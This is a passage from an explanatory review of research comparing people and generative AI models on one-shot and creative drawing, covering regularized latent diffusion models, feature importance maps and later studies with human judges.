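The last premise is that the model falls short because it relies on too many features. The group points out that guidance, which plays down features common to all categories, made the model's drawings more humanlike at low originality. But the conjecture also implies that concentrating on diagnostic features should leave more room for other features to vary. Guidance instead reduced originality, so the result only partly supports the conjecture.

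Even if the difference between the maps is real, it doesn't establish what causes the gap. The study compares people with one kind of model, and the two differ in many other ways, any of which could affect both the maps and the curves. For example, people draw in strokes and have seen real cats, while the model adjusts pixels and has seen only drawings. A proper test would be to change only how much a model relies on diagnostic features and check whether its curve moves towards the human one. The 2024 experiments by Boutin and colleagues came closer to this by adding regularizers that change how a diffusion model represents drawings internally.

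## Whether the gap between humans and machines has closed

The "gap" between people and models can mean several things in this research, and closing one gap need not close the others. People's drawings may be more original or more recognizable on average. Even when the averages match, people's most original drawings may be easier to recognize than a model's most original drawings, which is the gap the 2023 paper reported. A model may also produce humanlike drawings while relying on different parts of them than people do.

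Boutin and colleagues posted their 2024 paper in June and revised it in November. When it appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they still ended the abstract by calling the gap "almost closed". They are more careful in the body, where they conclude that two of their regularizers "narrow the gap" and that better combinations could eventually close it.

### How the 2024 models represent drawings

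The 2024 models are latent diffusion models. An autoencoder first learns to compress a drawing of 2,304 pixels into a code of 128 numbers (64 for Omniglot) and to rebuild the drawing from that code. A diffusion model then learns to generate new codes, with the exemplar's code as an input, and the autoencoder's decoder turns each new code into a drawing. The 2023 diffusion models removed noise directly from the pixels.

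The regularizer affects only the autoencoder, whose training minimizes

reconstruction error + β · L_reg,

where L_reg is the regularizer and β is its weight. Boutin and colleagues trained the diffusion stage in the same way every time and kept the guidance scale at 1. Differences between the models therefore come from how the autoencoder arranges its codes. This is a much cleaner comparison than the earlier ones between GANs, VAEs and diffusion models.

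The group tested six regularizers. Two were already standard in latent diffusion models: the KL regularizer, familiar from VAEs, which pulls the codes towards a simple reference distribution, and vector quantization, which replaces parts of a code with the nearest entries in a learned list. The classification regularizer trains the autoencoder to produce codes from which a simple classifier can identify the category. The SimCLR regularizer applies the training objective of the SimCLR critic to the codes. The other two, the prototype and Barlow regularizers, gave the most humanlike results.

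The prototype regularizer arranges codes so that each drawing is closer to its own exemplar than to other exemplars. For a drawing with code z whose exemplar has code z_y, the loss is

L_proto = −log [ exp(−d(z, z_y)) / Σₖ exp(−d(z, z_k)) ].

The sum covers the exemplars in the training batch, and d is the distance between two codes after a learned linear transformation. The equation printed in the paper omits the minus signs before the distances and would therefore push drawings away from their exemplars, but the explanation beside it is clear. If a drawing is 1 unit from its own exemplar and 2 and 3 units from two others, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Moving the drawing to within 0.5 units of its exemplar raises the fraction to 0.77 and lowers the loss to 0.27. The loss also falls when the other exemplars move further away, so drawings do not have to collapse onto their exemplar.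 The reconstruction error also discourages this collapse, because each code has to retain enough detail to rebuild its drawing.

The Barlow regularizer uses neither categories nor exemplars. It makes two altered copies of every drawing in a batch by cropping, rotating, shifting or distorting it, and converts each copy's code into 128 features. Let C_ij be the similarity, across the batch, between feature i of the first copies and feature j of the second copies. The loss is

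L_Barlow = Σᵢ (1 − C_ii)² + λ · Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} C_ij².

The first term is small when the alterations hardly change a feature's value from one copy of a drawing to the other. The second is small when different features carry different information. With 128 features, there are 128 terms of the first kind and 16,256 of the second, so the group set λ to 0.005 to keep the second kind from outweighing the first.

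Both regularizers have counterparts in theories of the brain. In prototype theory, people recognize new objects by their similarity to a typical example. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the brain encodes independent features to avoid redundancy. Boutin and colleagues take their results as a hint that people use similar biases, but they do not claim that people draw by removing noise.

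### How close the averages came

The group scored each model by its average originality and recognizability on QuickDraw-FS, then measured its distance from the human data point. For four of the regularizers, they report the smallest distance they found.

| Regularizer | Smallest distance from the human data point | Weight β at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.04 | 500 |
| Barlow | 0.08 | 30 |
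| SimCLR | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Classification | 0.15 | 5 |

At their best, the KL and vector quantization models produced drawings barely more recognizable than those of a latent diffusion model with no regularizer, and about as recognizable as those of a diffusion model working on pixels. In a preliminary experiment, the group combined the prototype and Barlow regularizers. The resulting model came closest of all to the human data point, with some of the Barlow models' originality and some of the prototype models' recognizability.

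A distance of 0.04 is small. The group rescaled originality so that the tested models spanned the range from 0 to 1, so the best prototype model differed from people's average by at most about 4% of that range. But the figure probably understates the gap. For each regularizer, the group chose the weight that brought the model closest to people on the test categories themselves. They also tried about 24 weights for the prototype regularizer and only 14 to 17 for each of the other three, and they did not calculate error bars. However, the best prototype weight was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better.

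The ranking is more trustworthy than the distances. The prototype and Barlow regularizers also did best on Omniglot.

### What the averages leave out

The 2022 comparison measured the diversity of the drawings, while the 2024 comparison measures their average originality. Identical drawings can all score high on originality if they differ from the exemplar, so a model can match people on this score without producing drawings as varied as theirs. This matters because the 2023 results suggested that a shared difference from the exemplar accounts for more of the models' originality than of people's.

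Averages also hide how well the classifier recognizes the most original drawings. For example, it might recognize 96% of the less original half of people's drawings and 94% of the more original half, but 100% and 90% of the corresponding halves of a model's drawings. If these halves have the same average originality for people and the model, the model matches people exactly on the 2024 plot, even though the classifier fails on 10% of the model's more original drawings and only 6% of people's. Some curves in the 2024 paper look like the generalization curves of 2023, but each point on them is a different model with its own value of β. The appendices break the results down by regularizer and weight, not by the originality of the drawings, so the paper provides no direct evidence that the 2023 gap has closed.

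The prototype model's success is also somewhat circular. Its regularizer has essentially the same objective as the Prototypical Net, the critic network that scores recognizability. Training a model to arrange drawings as this kind of classifier does could well make its drawings easier for the classifier to recognize, even if people would see no improvement.

The circularity may exaggerate the prototype model's lead, but it is unlikely to explain the whole benefit of regularization. The Barlow regularizer came second without sharing its objective with either critic, and separate data from people, described below, also put the prototype model first. The SimCLR regularizer gained no comparable advantage from sharing its objective with the SimCLR critic, which measures originality, but this is weaker evidence. People's drawings score high on recognizability, so anything that makes a model's drawings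 easier to classify tends to move the model towards the human data point. Sharing features with the originality critic does not push a model towards any particular level of originality. Scoring the same drawings with a different kind of classifier would be an easy way to test for circularity.

The dataset may also favour the prototype regularizer, because the regularizer trains a model to treat each exemplar as the centre of a cluster, and the group built QuickDraw-FS from clusters of this kind. The model might do less well with an exemplar that is unusual for its category, such as a telephone drawn from behind.

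Besides the doubts about their critic networks, Boutin and colleagues note that they tested only six regularizers, while hundreds of inductive biases have worked in one-shot classification, so others might match people better. Long training times are another limitation, at about 24 hours for the first stage and 72 for the second.

### Whether the models rely on the same features

To study the remaining gap, the researchers compared the models' feature importance maps with the human maps from the ClickMe-QuickDraw game. They divided the participants at random into two groups and averaged each group's maps for each of 25 categories. The two sets had a rank correlation of 0.88, which serves as a ceiling for the models. This is far higher than the 0.47 correlation between two individuals' maps because averaging removes much of the individual variation.

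The prototype model's maps correlated best with the human maps, followed by the Barlow model's. The difference between the two had a p-value of about 0.0005, low enough to remain significant after correction for the group's 21 comparisons. The KL, classification and SimCLR models were too close together to rank, but all five models correlated better than the one with no regularizer. The group left out vector quantization because its maps were meaningless. These tests compare the models with one another and don't test whether the best one reaches the human ceiling. They are good evidence that the gap in features has narrowed, but weaker evidence that it has nearly closed.

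The 2024 maps also measure something slightly different from the 2023 maps. The earlier formula compared the model's scores with and without the exemplar to isolate what the exemplar contributed. The 2024 formula uses only the score with the exemplar and translates it from codes into pixels through the decoder. A map can therefore highlight features that all drawings share. Since each regularizer also changes the decoder, a more humanlike map might partly reflect how the decoder turns codes into lines.

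Even so, the same two regularizers do best on both the scores and the maps. This fits the group's earlier conjecture that relying on the right features makes drawings more humanlike, but does not establish it, because a regularizer could improve the drawings and the maps independently.

### Later tests with human judges

In the 2024 paper, Boutin and colleagues illustrate the limits of commercial models at the time with OpenAI's DALL-E 3. They gave it a picture of a self-balancing bike with one wheel, and some of its variations lacked key features such as the single wheel. Two later studies had people judge drawings by AI models, but neither used the one-shot drawing task.

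Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, gave abstract shapes to 27 visual artists and 26 other people, who imagined pictures based on each shape and drew one of them. The researchers fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, on the human drawings and gave it the same shapes, with either a basic prompt or one that also included a participant's idea. 255 people rated the drawings without knowing who or what had made them.

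Raters scored the artists' drawings highest on the combined creativity scale, ahead of the non-artists' drawings by 0.42, the model's drawings with human ideas by 0.51 and its drawings from the basic prompt, without those ideas, by 0.97. The 0.09 difference between the non-artists and the model with human ideas was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two were equally creative. The non-artists scored significantly higher on originality, aesthetics and curiosity, three of the five ratings that made up the scale.

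Borrowed ideas thus removed most of the model's disadvantage relative to non-artists. In one-shot drawing, the exemplar supplies the subject, so a model that is poor at producing ideas for subjects could still do well. The result is compatible with the 2024 paper's claim but is a good reason not to extend it to visual creativity in general.

Rondini and colleagues also had an AI model, GPT-4o, rate the same drawings. Its ratings showed no significant overall difference between the drawings by people and those by the image generator, although the human raters found a clear one. Automated ratings can evidently miss a gap that people see, which makes the lack of human ratings in the Serre group's work more of a concern.

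*PainterBench*, the shape-completion test from September 2026, covers newer and more varied models. The researchers asked 14 multimodal language models to make the most original picture they could with a set of drawing tools. Crowd workers rated the models' drawings for creativity on a scale from 0 to 1, giving them an average of 0.56, compared with 0.41 for 300 human drawings from an earlier collection. The models averaged 0.45 for recognizability, and people averaged 0.53.

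The scores behind these averages vary widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.81 for creativity and 0.73 for recognizability, well above the human average on both. Three other models, two from Google's Gemini family and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, also beat the human average on both. On this test, humans no longer have an advantage over the best current models in making drawings that are both creative and recognizable.

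The lower recognizability of the other models' drawings may be due more to what they try to draw than to how well they can draw. Naming a subject for GPT-5.6 Luna raised its recognizability from 0.33 to 0.51, close to the human average. In a separate comparison, asking it for a drawing that a viewer could identify raised its recognizability from 0.35 to 0.52. *PainterBench* ran these checks on only one model, so others may respond differently.

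Rated creativity also differs from originality in the Serre group's sense, which is how far a drawing lies from an exemplar. The crowd workers judged how creative an idea was. A messy cat may be far from its exemplar without being creative, while a small change to the cat's expression may be a creative idea that barely increases the distance. *PainterBench* has no exemplar of a category, so a model cannot fail by drawing something outside the category.

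The models' drawings in the test lacked variety. GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 36 of its 150 drawings, and Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in half of its drawings. Each rater scored drawings one at a time, so this repetition did not lower the models' ratings. It is hard to say how much less varied the models are than people, because the human drawings came from a large collection by many people, and one person making 150 drawings would probably repeat some ideas too.

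### Why better models need not be more humanlike

Serre and Boutin have since returned to the question of which kind of training makes a model humanlike. They supervised Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, who trained networks that can both classify an image and estimate how probable it is. The training objective was, apart from a rescaling of the generative term,

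α · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D,

where L_G rewards the network for modelling the images and L_D for classifying them. The researchers trained networks at 11 values of α, from 0 (only classification) to 1 (only modelling), and compared them with people on six benchmarks. These covered judgments such as how glossy a surface looks and which parts of a photograph matter for recognizing an object. None involved drawing.

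On all six benchmarks, the most humanlike network had an intermediate value of α, between 0.3 and 0.8. This alone is not very surprising, because six random picks from the 11 values would all miss both ends about 30% of the time. Four of the six best values lay around 0.5 to 0.6, which is stronger evidence.

Chang Ortega and colleagues cite all three drawing studies among comparisons that do not isolate the effect of the learning objective, because the models also differ in other ways. The criticism applies well to the 2022 and 2023 papers but less to the 2024 one, which varied the regularizer while keeping the architecture and diffusion training the same. Their finding may also explain the 2024 results. Training an autoencoder only to rebuild drawings does not push it to separate categories, but adding the prototype regularizer does. Combining the two aims produced more humanlike drawings,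 much as it produced more humanlike judgments of photographs. The Barlow regularizer fits this explanation less well because it does not use categories.

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found that models have kept getting better at recognizing objects but have stopped becoming more like primate vision. This is compatible with the progress in drawing. A recognition model can improve by using any cue that works, whether or not people use it, while Boutin and colleagues chose their best drawing models for their closeness to people. A model could also match people's average scores by producing similar drawings through a process very unlike human vision.
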